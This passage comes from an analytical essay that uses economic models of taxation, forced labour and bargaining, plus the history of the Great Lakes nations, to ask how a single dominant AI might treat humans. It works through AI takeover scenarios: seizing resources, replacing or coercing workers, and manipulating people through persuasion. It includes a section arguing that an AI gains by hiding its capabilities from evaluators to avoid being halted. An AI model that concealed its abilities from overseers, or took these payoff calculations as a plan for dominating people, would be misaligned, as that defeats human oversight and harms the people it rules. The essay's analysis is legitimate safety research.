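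Olson's theory also gives people a reason to prefer a united bloc to several AIs taxing them separately. If several AIs can tax the same people, each ignores how much its own tax reduces what the others collect. The results below show what happens in the example if each AI sets the rate that is best for itself given the others' rates.

| Who taxes | Combined tax rate | Output | AIs collect | People keep |
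|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI or a united bloc | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Two AIs separately | 67% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| Nine AIs separately | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The opposite happens when rival AIs each hold their own territory and people can move between them. So whether rivalry helps people depends on whether the rivals compete to attract residents or exploit the same ones.

A stationary bandit is restrained only while he expects to stay. Olson explains that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, starting now, a ruler does better to leave it alone only if his discount factor is above 0.92. He can promise never to seize it, but an absolute ruler can overrule any court that tries to hold him to the promise. Olson finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers in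 history who always respected their subjects' property and contracts.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as close to a profit-maximiser, when Stalin and Mao were nothing like one. An AI with a simple goal might fit the theory better than they did. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no ideological reason to starve the people who supplied its zinc. But it would value tax revenue only as a way to make paperclips, so it would keep its taxpayers only while they were a better source of materials than any replacement.

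### A patient AI as tax collector

Thompson applies Olson's theory to an AI that people cannot escape because it has no serious rivals, the AIs have colluded, or people cannot move. As before, *S* is what the AI gains in a period when it takes everything. *T* is now the tax it collects each period, and *s* is what it can still take each period once people have lost the incentive to produce more. The AI taxes rather than taking everything if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, the same condition as for skimming among rivals.

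With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing forever is worth 400 and taking everything now is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient enough to act as a rational autocrat, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He thinks it might even nurture people for what they produce. But a long life doesn't guarantee patience. An AI whose goal is to finish a particular project by the end of the year has no use for taxes collected later, however long it could last.

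A patient AI will tax humans rather than take everything at once only if it also expects their output to stay useful. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95 a year, which makes it more patient than most people, but each year there is a 30 per cent chance that nothing people make, new or stored, will be of any further use to it. It then values future taxes as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and takes everything now.

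Thompson's people have no moves in this version of the game. The AI's revenue would collapse if everyone went on strike and produced only what they needed, but Olson explains why large populations rarely act together even when all of them would gain. A farmer who joins a strike loses the half of her crop's value that she would have kept after tax, and her strike alone hardly affects the AI's revenue, so she does better to keep farming whatever the others do.

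### When machines can replace the taxpayers

Thompson's tax model assumes that the AI cannot get more by putting its own machines on people's land than by taxing them. In a footnote, he argues from comparative advantage that the AI's processing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering than in making zinc.

That may be a good reason to let people work, but it leaves out what people use up. An AI that removed them would gain their land, energy and materials as well as losing their work. Let *R* be what it could earn each period from those resources with machines. Taking everything now is then worth *S* + δ*R*/(1 − δ), and the AI taxes only if

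δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 40. It assumes for now that the machines cost nothing to build.

| What machines would earn each period (*R*) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | none |

Once machines can earn the AI as much as it would collect by taxing humans (*R* ≥ *T*), it loses no future income by taking everything now. Taking everything is then better than taxing at any discount factor below 1, so Thompson's conclusion that catastrophe requires an impatient AI holds only while *R* is below *T*.

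An AI would actually have to build the machines, which changes how patience affects its choice. Suppose the machines cost 160 and earn 50 per period, starting in the next period. The AI can tax people, plunder them and live off whatever they still produce, or plunder them and replace them with machines.

| Discount factor | Tax | Plunder | Plunder and replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −10 |
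| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 890 |

Here the AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.91. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one is willing to pay for machines that earn slightly more than people do. If a superhuman AI is extremely patient, as Thompson argues it will be, it would therefore choose the machines over taxing people.

Replacement threatens people only where they and the machines need the same resources. If the AI can build its factories in a desert or on the Moon, it can have the machines' output and still tax people. But it would also have to guard and administer its subjects. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep captives, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to be worth guarding. If the AI's time were very valuable, people could likewise come to produce too little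 to be worth the effort of ruling them, even if nothing replaced them.

An AI that could not yet build the machines might tax people until it could. People who foresaw this would have reason to stop the AI's development while they still had the power. Mohseni models the problem in two periods. In the first, people can halt the change to a more capable and independent AI and keep their present terms. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again in the second period, when the AI is stronger. People halt the change if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when some division of the gains would have benefited both sides. A binding promise would prevent the loss of those gains, but only if the AI could not break it after becoming stronger.

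The AI would then gain from hiding how capable it was. Suppose humans would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. If the AI stood to gain 100 from continued development, and evaluators had a 30 per cent chance of detecting the concealment, then in Mohseni's model it would hide its capability if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 70. AIs that care about people would also hide it if they valued continued development. A lone AI's good behaviour as a tax collector while it still needed people would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it could do without them.

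### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last version, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people. He has in mind many AIs with uncertain claims to the same zinc, but a lone AI about to leave Earth for good would be in a similar position. It would have no reason to leave people anything to tax the next year.

People know that the AI will take whatever surplus they produce, so they produce only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can take this small amount, for a payoff of *s*, or ignore people and put its effort elsewhere, for a payoff of *I*. It can also pay in advance for zinc that people will make later. The trade is worth *E* to the AI when the zinc arrives, and β is its discount factor over the wait. If *I* is larger than *s*, the AI pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*, or

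β ≥ *I*/*E*.

With *S* = 100, *E* = 50, *I* = 30 and *s* = 10, the AI pays if β is at least 0.6. At β = 0.9, the future zinc is worth 45 today, more than the 30 it would get from ignoring people. At β = 0.5, the zinc is worth only 25, so the AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

This argument is attractive because no AI, however strong, can seize something that does not exist yet. It also doesn't require people to organise, because each producer has a private reason to make no surplus without payment. A taxed farmer, by contrast, gains by working while others strike. Thompson says this world is worse for people than one in which the AI taxes them, but by his own ranking, people who are paid in advance get their best available outcome.

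The result depends heavily on the payoffs Thompson assumes. In the credit version, he ranks buying zinc above robbing people who produce only for themselves (*E* > *s*). In the tax version, he ranks buying below robbing people who have stopped producing a surplus (*s* > *E*), although the two kinds of robbery are very similar. If *s* is 10 in both versions, buying must be worth less than 10 to the taxing AI, but it is worth 50 in the credit example. If *E* were 8 and the other numbers stayed the same, even the most patient AI would ignore people rather than pay them.

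If buying were worth 50 in the tax version too, it would yield more per period than the tax of 40, and an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.56 would trade. Buying could be worth that much if people worked much harder for pay than under taxation. Thompson's two models don't settle whether a lone AI would trade or tax, because he decides that when he ranks the payoffs.

People might also break their promise to deliver. Thompson's payoffs include what the AI seizes from people who take the advance and do no work, but not the effort those people save by not making the zinc. If they valued the saved effort at 20 and the AI could seize only 10, they would do better to break the promise, and an AI that expected this would not pay the advance. The AI could prevent default by threatening a worse punishment, but an AI that can force people to finish work they have been paid for can probably force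 them to do it without pay. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI takes back its payment after delivery, so the advance is safest for people in a form they use up at once, such as food or medical treatment.

### An AI that needs no one

The arguments about taxes and credit apply only if the AI wants something people produce. Mohseni also considers an AI that is completely independent of humans (θ = 1). People add nothing to this AI's output, so if it doesn't care about them, it loses something with every unit of resources they keep. It would still leave them a share if it would lose more by fighting for that share than it would gain.

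Let γ be the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity. At θ = 1, the AI will accept any human share smaller than γ. People can therefore end up better off than before AI only if γ is larger than xₕ, the share that would leave them as well off as before. In the earlier example, where AI had made people's resources five times as productive, xₕ was 0.2, so people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce.

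An AI that still needed people a little would give up more. If cooperation were worth 10 per cent of its output (θ = 0.9) and it would lose 15 per cent in a conflict, it would give up as much as 25 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent that people need. Neither the value of cooperation nor the threat of conflict would be enough alone.

Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI grows more capable, because the same damage becomes a smaller part of a larger output. The share people need may also shrink if AI makes their resources more productive. The table shows a hypothetical case in which people can always destroy 10 units of output. In the third column their productivity stays at five times the pre-AI level, and in the last it grows in proportion to the AI's output.

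| AI's possible output | Loss people can impose (γ) | Share people need, productivity fixed | Share people need, productivity growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 0.4% |

If people's productivity stays fixed, they lose their protection somewhere between the first row and the second. If their productivity keeps pace, a constant ability to do damage is still enough to protect them. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point.

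Even a large γ would make a good deal possible, but not certain. An AI with as much bargaining power as the model allows would offer people only what they would have after a conflict. It would also do better if people did not exist, so it would gain from anything that made them less able to hurt it, such as disarming them or moving its factories out of their reach. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can already prevent any threat to its supremacy. People might still sabotage some of its power stations, but it is hard to see how they could keep the ability to destroy a fifth of its output.

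### An AI that wants nothing people have

An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without using anything that belongs to people, they would be no worse off when bargaining failed, even without any leverage. He also discusses an argument by Barnett that people who care only about consumption take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm them. For example, an AI whose task was to prove a list of theorems might finish the list and have no use for farmland.

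This is probably the best argument for expecting a lone AI to be harmless out of self-interest, but it depends entirely on the AI's goal. Mohseni assumes an AI whose use for resources keeps growing with its abilities. For such an AI, a human city is a supply of land, metal and energy. An AI with a bounded goal would be safer for people if it had enough resources before it reached their land. People who wanted only food and housing would be easier to satisfy than people who also wanted to be able to correct the AI.

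An AI could also harm people without wanting anything from them, for example by heating the planet with its factories. Thompson suggests that people might bribe it to stop, as the economist Ronald Coase proposed for disputes over pollution. Suppose the heat costs people 500 and moving the factories would cost the AI 20. Any payment between 20 and 500 would benefit both sides, and people would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse.

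However, people would have to own something worth at least 20 to the AI, which is assumed to want nothing they have. Even if they did, a dominant AI could take it and keep its factories where they were. The bribe works only if people pay with something the AI cannot seize, such as future work, but an AI that wants their work is not fully independent of them.

### People who rule through AI

The dominant party could also be a government, a company or a small group of people whose AIs obey them. Mohseni treats this as the same bargaining problem with a different party on the stronger side. An obedient AI does not make ordinary people any more useful to whoever commands it.

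Olson's comparison of autocrats with democratic majorities helps explain what would change. Suppose both take a third of national income in tax, and the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat gains that dollar but loses another because there is less income to tax, so he breaks even. If the members of a ruling majority also earn a third of national income from their own jobs and businesses, they lose two dollars, so they gain by lowering the tax. McGuire and Olson prove that such a majority always takes less for itself than an autocrat would. But if the ruling group earned all its income from data centres, it would lose only tax revenue when other people's farms and shops declined, and it might need little of that revenue.

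The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this with the resource curse. States that live mainly on rents from a resource such as oil tend to raise ordinary people's living standards less than states with more diverse economies do. Governments and companies that lived on income from AI would face similar incentives, because they would get no return on educating people, employing them or supporting the unemployed. Drago and Laine expect them to stop investing in people whose work they no longer need.

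The best-known study of oil and politics, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. That would fit the idea that rulers are less accountable when their income takes few workers to produce, since most crops take many workers to grow.

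Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. First, oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support. Second, it pays for stronger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may fail to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. The first explanation is less bleak than Drago and Laine's account, because it means rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still pay them to stay quiet. In Mohseni's terms, citizens can still impose a cost. The second suggests how AI could remove that reason to pay, if machines did the work of the police.

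Later research casts doubt on how general the pattern is. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political regime. Oil income therefore does not make autocracy inevitable, and a government that relied on AI income might also remain democratic, especially if its institutions were already strong.

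The comparison with oil is also limited because these studies measure how democratic a state is, not whether its people are safe or well fed. Some autocratic oil states provide generously for their citizens. Every ruler in Ross's data also needed human soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse orders. A group with capable and obedient AIs might need none of them.

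## Paying people versus commanding them

An AI that doesn't need human work has no reason to pay for it or to force people to do it. But there could be a long period in which one AI, or a small group with obedient AIs, can overrule everyone else and still has some use for people. In Armstrong's example of hamburgers and videos, such an AI gains more by commanding a person than by trading with them, unless guarding the person uses more than 900 joules a day. Economists have studied what determines the resources needed to guard or supervise workers, both in firms and on plantations.

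### What markets and managers cost

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so much work takes place inside firms, where managers give orders, if markets allocate work as well as economists believed. He answered that using a market is costly, because the buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, for a wage. Giving orders has costs too, because managers make more mistakes as they control more work. A firm therefore grows until organising one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying it from outside.

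Suppose a hotel needs a plumber 200 times a year, and arranging each visit costs 30 on top of the repair. The hotel spends 6,000 a year on arrangements, so it does better to employ a plumber if managing him costs less than that. A bookshop that needs only one repair a year does better to hire a plumber for that visit.

Coase's theory explains why someone who buys labour may want obedience along with it, but a worker such as his plumber can resign. A dominant AI could demand obedience without paying wages. The losses from managers' mistakes matter more for such an AI, because they limit how much anyone can usefully command.

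In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek explained why a central planner would make such mistakes. Good decisions depend on knowledge of local and temporary circumstances, which is scattered among people who mostly never write it down. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. By the time statistics about empty holds reached a planning office, the ships would have left. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, though few of them know why.

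An AI that lacked the shipper's knowledge would have reason to let him make his own decisions and keep some of the profit, since he wouldn't look for half-empty ships if he gained nothing from it. But the AI would not have to give him the full value of his work. If a tenth of the profit were enough to keep him looking, the AI could take the rest.

### Effort, care and supervision

In *Slavery versus Labor*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira (2021) ask when someone would buy a slave rather than hire a free worker, and they point to two savings besides the wage. Slaves cannot leave at will, so the owner spends less on replacing them. He can also punish them physically, which makes his orders cheaper to enforce.

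These savings are larger in some kinds of work than in others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that close supervision and pain suit work that depends mainly on effort, while ordinary rewards suit work that depends mainly on care. Fear can make people carry heavier loads, but it makes them worse at delicate work, and a worker who hates his master can do a lot of damage to a vineyard. An overseer can also see at once whether someone is carrying ore, while a badly pruned vine may look fine until the next harvest.

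In the silver mines of Potosí in the late colonial period, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. The best arrangement of oars on a galley needed skilled rowers, which was one reason to use free crews. Fenoaltea also estimates that each careless slave on an American plantation could ruin about $200 of property, a quarter of the average slave's price. A Roman slave tended vines that had cost about five times his own price to plant. Fenoaltea thinks this difference in crops explains why slave gangs were less efficient on Roman plantations than in the New World.

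Owners could also change the work to make it easier to control by force. The National Humanities Center describes how plantations with gang labour divided cultivation into simple tasks, so that an overseer could watch field hands closely as they worked in step. But according to *Slavery and information* (2013), masters had to offer rewards in occupations where they could not easily tell how well a slave was working, and they freed slaves who performed well. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* likewise argues that Roman owners freed slaves often enough to give the others a reason to cooperate. The promise of freedom is valuable only if there is a free society to join, and an AI that ruled the whole Earth could release people from a particular job but not from its power.

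The cost of supervision can determine whether an employer does better by paying people or commanding them. Suppose a person can produce goods worth 100 a day. A free worker wants a wage of 60 and needs no guarding. A commanded worker gets a ration that costs 20, but the employer also pays for supervision and loses something to carelessness and sabotage. Command is better for the employer whenever supervision and these losses total less than 40, the difference between the wage and the ration.

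| Work | Supervision | Damage | Employer keeps under command | Employer keeps when paying 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying ore, human overseers | 10 | 5 | 65 | 40 |
| Tending vines, human overseers | 30 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Carrying ore, cheap machine monitoring | 1 | 1 | 78 | 40 |
| Tending vines, cheap machine monitoring | 3 | 5 | 72 | 40 |

With human overseers, the employer would command the ore carriers and pay the vine workers. With cheap monitoring it would command both.

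But people can ask for a wage of 60 because they have somewhere else to go. If the AI controlled all the land and food, they might accept 21 to avoid starving. Paying them would then leave the AI with 79, more than it would get from command in any row of the table, and it would need no guards. People would sign their contracts willingly, but they would be hardly better off than under command. We can therefore infer little about how well people live from the fact that an AI pays them, unless they could also refuse the work and still have something worth having.

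### Force and the worker's alternatives

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can use force to make a worker's alternatives worse. The employer spends money on "guns", which stand for anything from armed guards to confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. He then offers a contract with a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses suffers a harm of *g* before escaping to an alternative worth *ū*, so she accepts a contract worth at least *ū* − *g* to her. She then chooses how hard to work, which determines her chance of success. The employer sees whether she succeeds but cannot dictate her effort.

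Each extra unit of threatened harm lets the employer pay a worker one unit less when she succeeds. If she succeeds 60 per cent of the time, that saves him 0.6 units on average, so he adds threats until another unit would cost him more than that. The harder she works, the more often he would have to pay her and the more he saves by threatening her, so force and effort rise together.

Most of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's other results follow from this. When force becomes cheaper, people work harder and are worse off. People with better alternatives work less hard and face less force, so they gain more from an improvement in their alternatives than the improvement itself is worth. A forced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer gains more from making her work hard. Force always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, because it is a wasteful way to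 transfer value from the worker to the employer. If force is cheap enough, people work past the point where the extra output is worth the effort.

A dominant AI would probably be a very productive employer that could use force easily, and people would have few alternatives to working for it. In the model, all three conditions make people worse off. Escaping might not help much either, because the worker may end up with another employer who uses force. If the chance of this is γ, each extra unit of force that the average employer uses lowers the value of escaping by γ/(1 − γ). This reduction is 1 when γ is one half and 9 when γ is 90 per cent. Being able to leave for a rival AI is therefore worth much less if most rivals use force too.

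Having a scarce skill could help people or hurt them. Scarcity makes their output more valuable, so forcing them to work becomes more profitable. It also raises what free employers will offer, which makes force less profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in Western Europe after the Black Death, when serfdom declined. In Eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and Western demand for farm goods was high, serfdom spread as the population fell. Under an AI that allowed no free employers, only the first effect would remain.

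The model provides another reason for Fenoaltea's pattern of employers using force less in work that takes skill and training. Forced workers who become more useful to their employer will face more force, so they have reason to stay bad at the job, or even to sabotage the employer's equipment. They would rather learn skills they could use after escaping.

All these results assume that the employer cannot control effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if he could dictate it, better alternatives would no longer reduce force. He would also use more force than before in the example above, because each unit of threat would save him a full unit of pay instead of 0.6, as long as there was pay left to cut. With perfect monitoring, everyone would obey, so nobody would be punished. A dominant AI's rule could therefore look peaceful even though the threats behind it were greater than under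 a human overseer.

### Slave-owners and promises

Thompson discusses enslavement only briefly, and thinks much the same reasoning applies to it as to taxation by a patient ruler. Thompson calls an AI that owned people a "rational slave-owner". If it were patient, it would give people food, health care and education whenever these increased what it could extract from them over time. It would also avoid torture insofar as torture reduced output.

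The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Fenoaltea's distinction suggests that pain can increase output in simple physical work, so an owner's self-interest would not always rule out inflicting it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercive employers invest in their workers only in ways that raise what the workers produce for them by more than it raises what the workers could earn elsewhere. Such an owner would teach a miner to operate the ore crusher but not to read a map of the border. An interest in output also gives the owner no reason to look after people who are too old or ill to work.

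Thompson also suggests, more hopefully, that an AI might limit its own powers so that people would invest more, as rulers have sometimes done. It might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair hearing before it took anything. It would give up the chance to seize everything now, but it would have more to tax later.

Suppose people who expect the AI to rob them plant only yearly crops, from which it collects 30 a year. If they trusted its promise not to rob them, they would plant orchards, and it would collect 40 a year. But it could seize the grown orchards at any time for a gain of 300, after which people would go back to yearly crops. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the promise is worth 40/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 300 + 30δ/(1 − δ), so the AI keeps the promise only if δ is at least 0.963. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would keep it. If there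 were also a 5 per cent chance each year that the AI would stop needing anything people grew, its effective discount factor would fall to about 0.94 (0.99 × 0.95), and it would break the promise. People who suspected this would not plant orchards. The more valuable their investments became, the more the AI would gain by seizing them.

Thompson doesn't say who would enforce the limits, and he describes people in this part of his model as "at the whim of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Human rulers who accepted limits usually faced nobles with soldiers, or lenders who could refuse the next loan. A dominant AI could build a separate system to punish it for breaking its promises, but it would no longer be dominant if that system could overrule it. Otherwise, the AI would keep its promises only as long as they suited it.

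The best candidate for an enforcer would be inside the dominant power. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic as well as a dictator, so a single authority could be made up of many AIs and people who had to agree to any change in the rules. People would then rely on divisions within the ruling power, much as they would rely on divisions between powers in a multipolar world. A lone AI with one set of goals would have no such divisions.

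### An AI that watches, predicts and builds

Supervision is the easiest of these costs for an AI to reduce. Cameras and software could follow every worker at once, and a system trained to assess vine pruning could judge each cut as the worker made it. Fenoaltea's point about fear would still hold, because better cameras don't make frightened people more careful. For delicate work, the AI might therefore do better with rewards than with threats. But the reward need not be anything like a market wage, and for someone living on rations it could be better food or a day off.

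Hayek's argument is harder to dismiss. With sensors, an AI could find out which ships were half-empty, probably before the shipper knew. But people under command also have reason to hide what they know. Soviet factory managers understated what their plants could make, because meeting a high target this year meant a higher one next year. A worker who found a quicker way to prune would keep it to herself if sharing it only raised her quota. An AI that modelled people very well might see how fast she could work when she tried and infer what she was hiding. As long as it could not, it would have to let her keep some of the gain.

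An AI could also use prices without paying people. Large companies charge their own divisions for one another's services, so that each division uses only what it needs. A million copies of one AI could likewise bid against one another for power and chips. Hayek's reasoning would then apply fully to the AI's economy, and all the money would stay within the AI.

Coase expected inventions such as the telephone to make firms larger, because they made it easier to manage work at a distance. But he noted that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, so their effect on firm size depends on whether that cost or the cost of managing falls further. AI could make contracts very cheap to write and enforce, which favours buying work over directing it. Cheaper contracts wouldn't change the result in the example of ore and vines, though, because the calculation already assumed that contracts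 cost nothing, and the employer still saved 40 a day by replacing the wage with a ration.

If the AI could build a machine that did either job for 15 a day, it would keep 85, more than it could get from human workers under any of the arrangements above. It would then have no reason to pay workers or to guard them. Whether machines or monitoring became cheap first could therefore matter a great deal. If machines did, an AI might stop employing people before commanding them became worthwhile. There would be a period in which human work was still valuable and force was the cheapest way to get it if monitoring became cheap first.

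An AI might still pay people to keep their goodwill, since even if it watched everyone, it could miss the one worker who was planning sabotage. Suppose each worker adds 50 to the value of a project, and one in a hundred will wreck equipment worth 10,000. The expected damage is 100 per worker, so the AI would do better to employ nobody. If good pay reduced the number of saboteurs to one in a thousand, the expected damage would fall to 10 per worker, and hiring people would be worthwhile as long as the extra pay came to less than 40 each. But if machines could do the work, the AI could prevent the damage by keeping people away from the equipment.

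### Persuasion

A dominant AI might not need to pay or threaten people if it could persuade them to help. In published experiments, language models have matched and sometimes outperformed human persuaders.

People who donate to charity give up something of their own without payment, often because someone persuaded them. Working for years is a much larger sacrifice than giving some money, and people who give to a good cause may be doing what they would want to do on reflection. But the possibility of such appeals undermines the assumption that an AI would have to offer people something of value to get their cooperation. If the AI can convince vine workers that their work serves a great purpose, it may get careful work in return for only a ration, without the resentment that makes forced workers careless.

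Persuasion also weakens the case for trade when people do get paid. A voluntary bargain is usually thought to benefit both sides because either could have turned it down. This reasoning assumes that people can judge what they are agreeing to. Suppose someone can estimate a contract's value only to within $10, and an AI can predict her errors. The AI can offer her only contracts that she overvalues by nearly $10, and charge almost what she thinks they are worth. She then loses nearly $10 each time she signs, although nobody has lied to her or forced her.

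People already deal with insurers and drug companies that know far more than they do, and mostly benefit. Regulators, rival firms and independent advisers help them do so. With many competing AIs, people could ask one AI to check another's contracts, if they had reason to trust the one checking. With a single dominant AI, any adviser capable of spotting a trick in a contract would belong to the AI offering it. That AI could refuse to offer contracts that would harm people, but it would need to know what was good for them and care about it. Defenders of the trade argument wanted to show that people could be safe even if the AI didn't meet those conditions.

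### Ants

Assadi's point that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them comes from Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants*. If ants could understand an offer, they could, for example, leave a house and save its owner the trouble of killing them. Grace argues that AIs would be in the same position towards people only if people were better than AIs at many tasks, and AIs were eager to pay people to do them but couldn't tell them so.

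Grace is right that an AI could at least tell people to get out of the way. Communication makes a peaceful deal possible, but the terms people could get still depend on what would happen without one. If removing a village by force would cost the AI 20, it would pay the villagers no more than 20 to leave, even if their homes were worth 500 to them.

People communicate with some animals without really trading with them. A sheepdog understands commands and works for rewards, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Over many generations, people have bred dogs that like to please them. A dominant AI that could talk to people might treat them similarly, using schooling and persuasion to shape what they wanted instead of bargaining with them.

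Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Grace that communication is only one of several conditions for trade, and that people would fail a different one, efficiency. He holds that some technology can do anything a human can do while using fewer resources. He imagines a version of *The Matrix* in which machines pay people to generate electricity by pedalling. The machines could explain the job, and some people would do it reliably, but there are better ways to make electricity. Rough figures support this. Someone who pedals at 75 watts for eight hours generates 0.6 kilowatt-hours and needs food containing about 4 kilowatt-hours of energy. Burning that food in a power station with 35 per cent efficiency would generate 1.4 kilowatt-hours.

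An AI's greater efficiency doesn't by itself rule out trade with people. The person in Armstrong's example was worse than the AI at making both hamburgers and videos, and the AI still gained by buying videos. The AI could also gain by buying the cyclist's electricity if she grew her food on land it had no use for. Yudkowsky's reply is decisive where the AI can put her land and food to other uses, because employing her then costs it more than the machine would. Restrepo's ceiling on wages is the cost of the machine, so the same reply explains how that ceiling could fall below what a person needs to live.

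Yudkowsky's claim is about what technology can eventually do, but an AI might become dominant well before then. It would still need people to run power stations and chip factories while it built their replacements, and it would have good reason to let them believe the arrangement was permanent.

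## Strong and weak peoples in history

For more than a century, the Native nations around the Great Lakes dealt with European empires that had far more people, ships and guns, and they often got good terms. While France and Britain competed in the region, both traded goods for furs and help in war. After 1815 only the United States was left, and within a generation most of these nations had lost most of their land. This history suggests that rivalry among strong powers protects weaker peoples, but other conditions changed as well, and some conquered peoples elsewhere kept their property under a single power.

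### Between two empires

In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White studies the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815. Its Algonquian-speaking peoples and the newcomers worked out common ways of trading, making alliances and settling disputes, often by misreading each other in ways that suited both. White calls this arrangement a middle ground. He argues that it arose where a state met peoples without one, power was roughly balanced, each side wanted something the other had, and neither could gather enough force to compel the other. Deloria, in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway*, emphasises White's remark that whites could "neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

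Rivalry between empires helped to create these conditions, though it is not on White's list. In *An Indian History Of Early America*, White explains that each empire needed Native peoples to defend it against the others, which gave Native peoples more freedom to decide how to live. The French in Canada were too few to hold the region without allies. A hunter who disliked French prices could take his furs to the British post at Oswego on Lake Ontario, so French officers gave presents of gunpowder, cloth and tools to keep their allies. SuperSummary's study guide to White's book quotes his observation that Native people saw exchange as a father's generosity to his children, and complained only when the father became less generous.

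White adds that no empire hesitated to use force where it worked. In 1729 a French commander on the lower Mississippi demanded land from the Natchez for a plantation. They revolted, and within two years the French had destroyed them as a nation. France was still competing with Britain for allies elsewhere, and that rivalry protected peoples whose help an empire wanted. It didn't save the Natchez because the French wanted their land more than their help.

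Some later historians think White's model gives Europeans too large a role. Juliana Barr argues that Native nations dominated Texas by their own strength, and Kathleen DuVal argues that they controlled the Arkansas valley until about 1815. Where that was true, those nations did not need a rivalry between empires to protect them.

### What happened when one empire left

French commanders surrendered Canada in 1760, and France formally gave up nearly all its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, saw little reason to keep giving gifts for Native goodwill. He cut them back and restricted sales of gunpowder, which Native hunters had come to depend on. Mohseni's bidding model predicts a similar fall in payments when one of two bidders drops out.

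In the spring of 1763 the Great Lakes nations attacked. Pontiac, an Odawa leader, besieged Detroit, while other groups captured most of the forts in the region and besieged Fort Pitt. The legal scholar Eric Kades (2000), in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, puts the number of whites killed at 2,000 or more, though one of the historians he cites gives that figure for people killed or captured. Britain recalled Amherst. In October a royal proclamation reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Native nations, and British officials went back to giving presents. Pontiac made peace in 1766.

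These nations regained much of what Amherst had taken from them without help from a second empire. They had leverage because they could do damage that would have cost Britain far more than the presents. Rivalry between empires may also have helped, because many of the fighters hoped that France would return. The gains were fragile, since Britain failed to keep its own colonists east of the mountains.

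American independence created a second pair of rivals, Britain and the United States. Britain kept Detroit and several other posts on American soil and supplied the nations that were resisting American settlers. Those nations defeated two American expeditions in 1790 and 1791. In 1794 General Anthony Wayne beat them at Fallen Timbers, close to a British fort, and the garrison shut its gates against the retreating warriors because Britain did not want a war with the United States. A year later the defeated nations gave up most of what is now Ohio. The rivalry had brought them weapons, but no protection when they most needed it. People who relied on one AI to defend them from another could end up in the same position, since their defender would also have to weigh the damage from fighting an equal.

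Britain and the United States went to war in 1812, and many Native nations sided with Britain. At the peace talks of 1814, British negotiators asked for a permanent Native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand. After that, the nations south of the border had no other power to turn to. In a passage Kades quotes, White dates the end of the middle ground to when those nations lost "the power to force whites onto the middle ground".

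### Furs, land, disease and numbers

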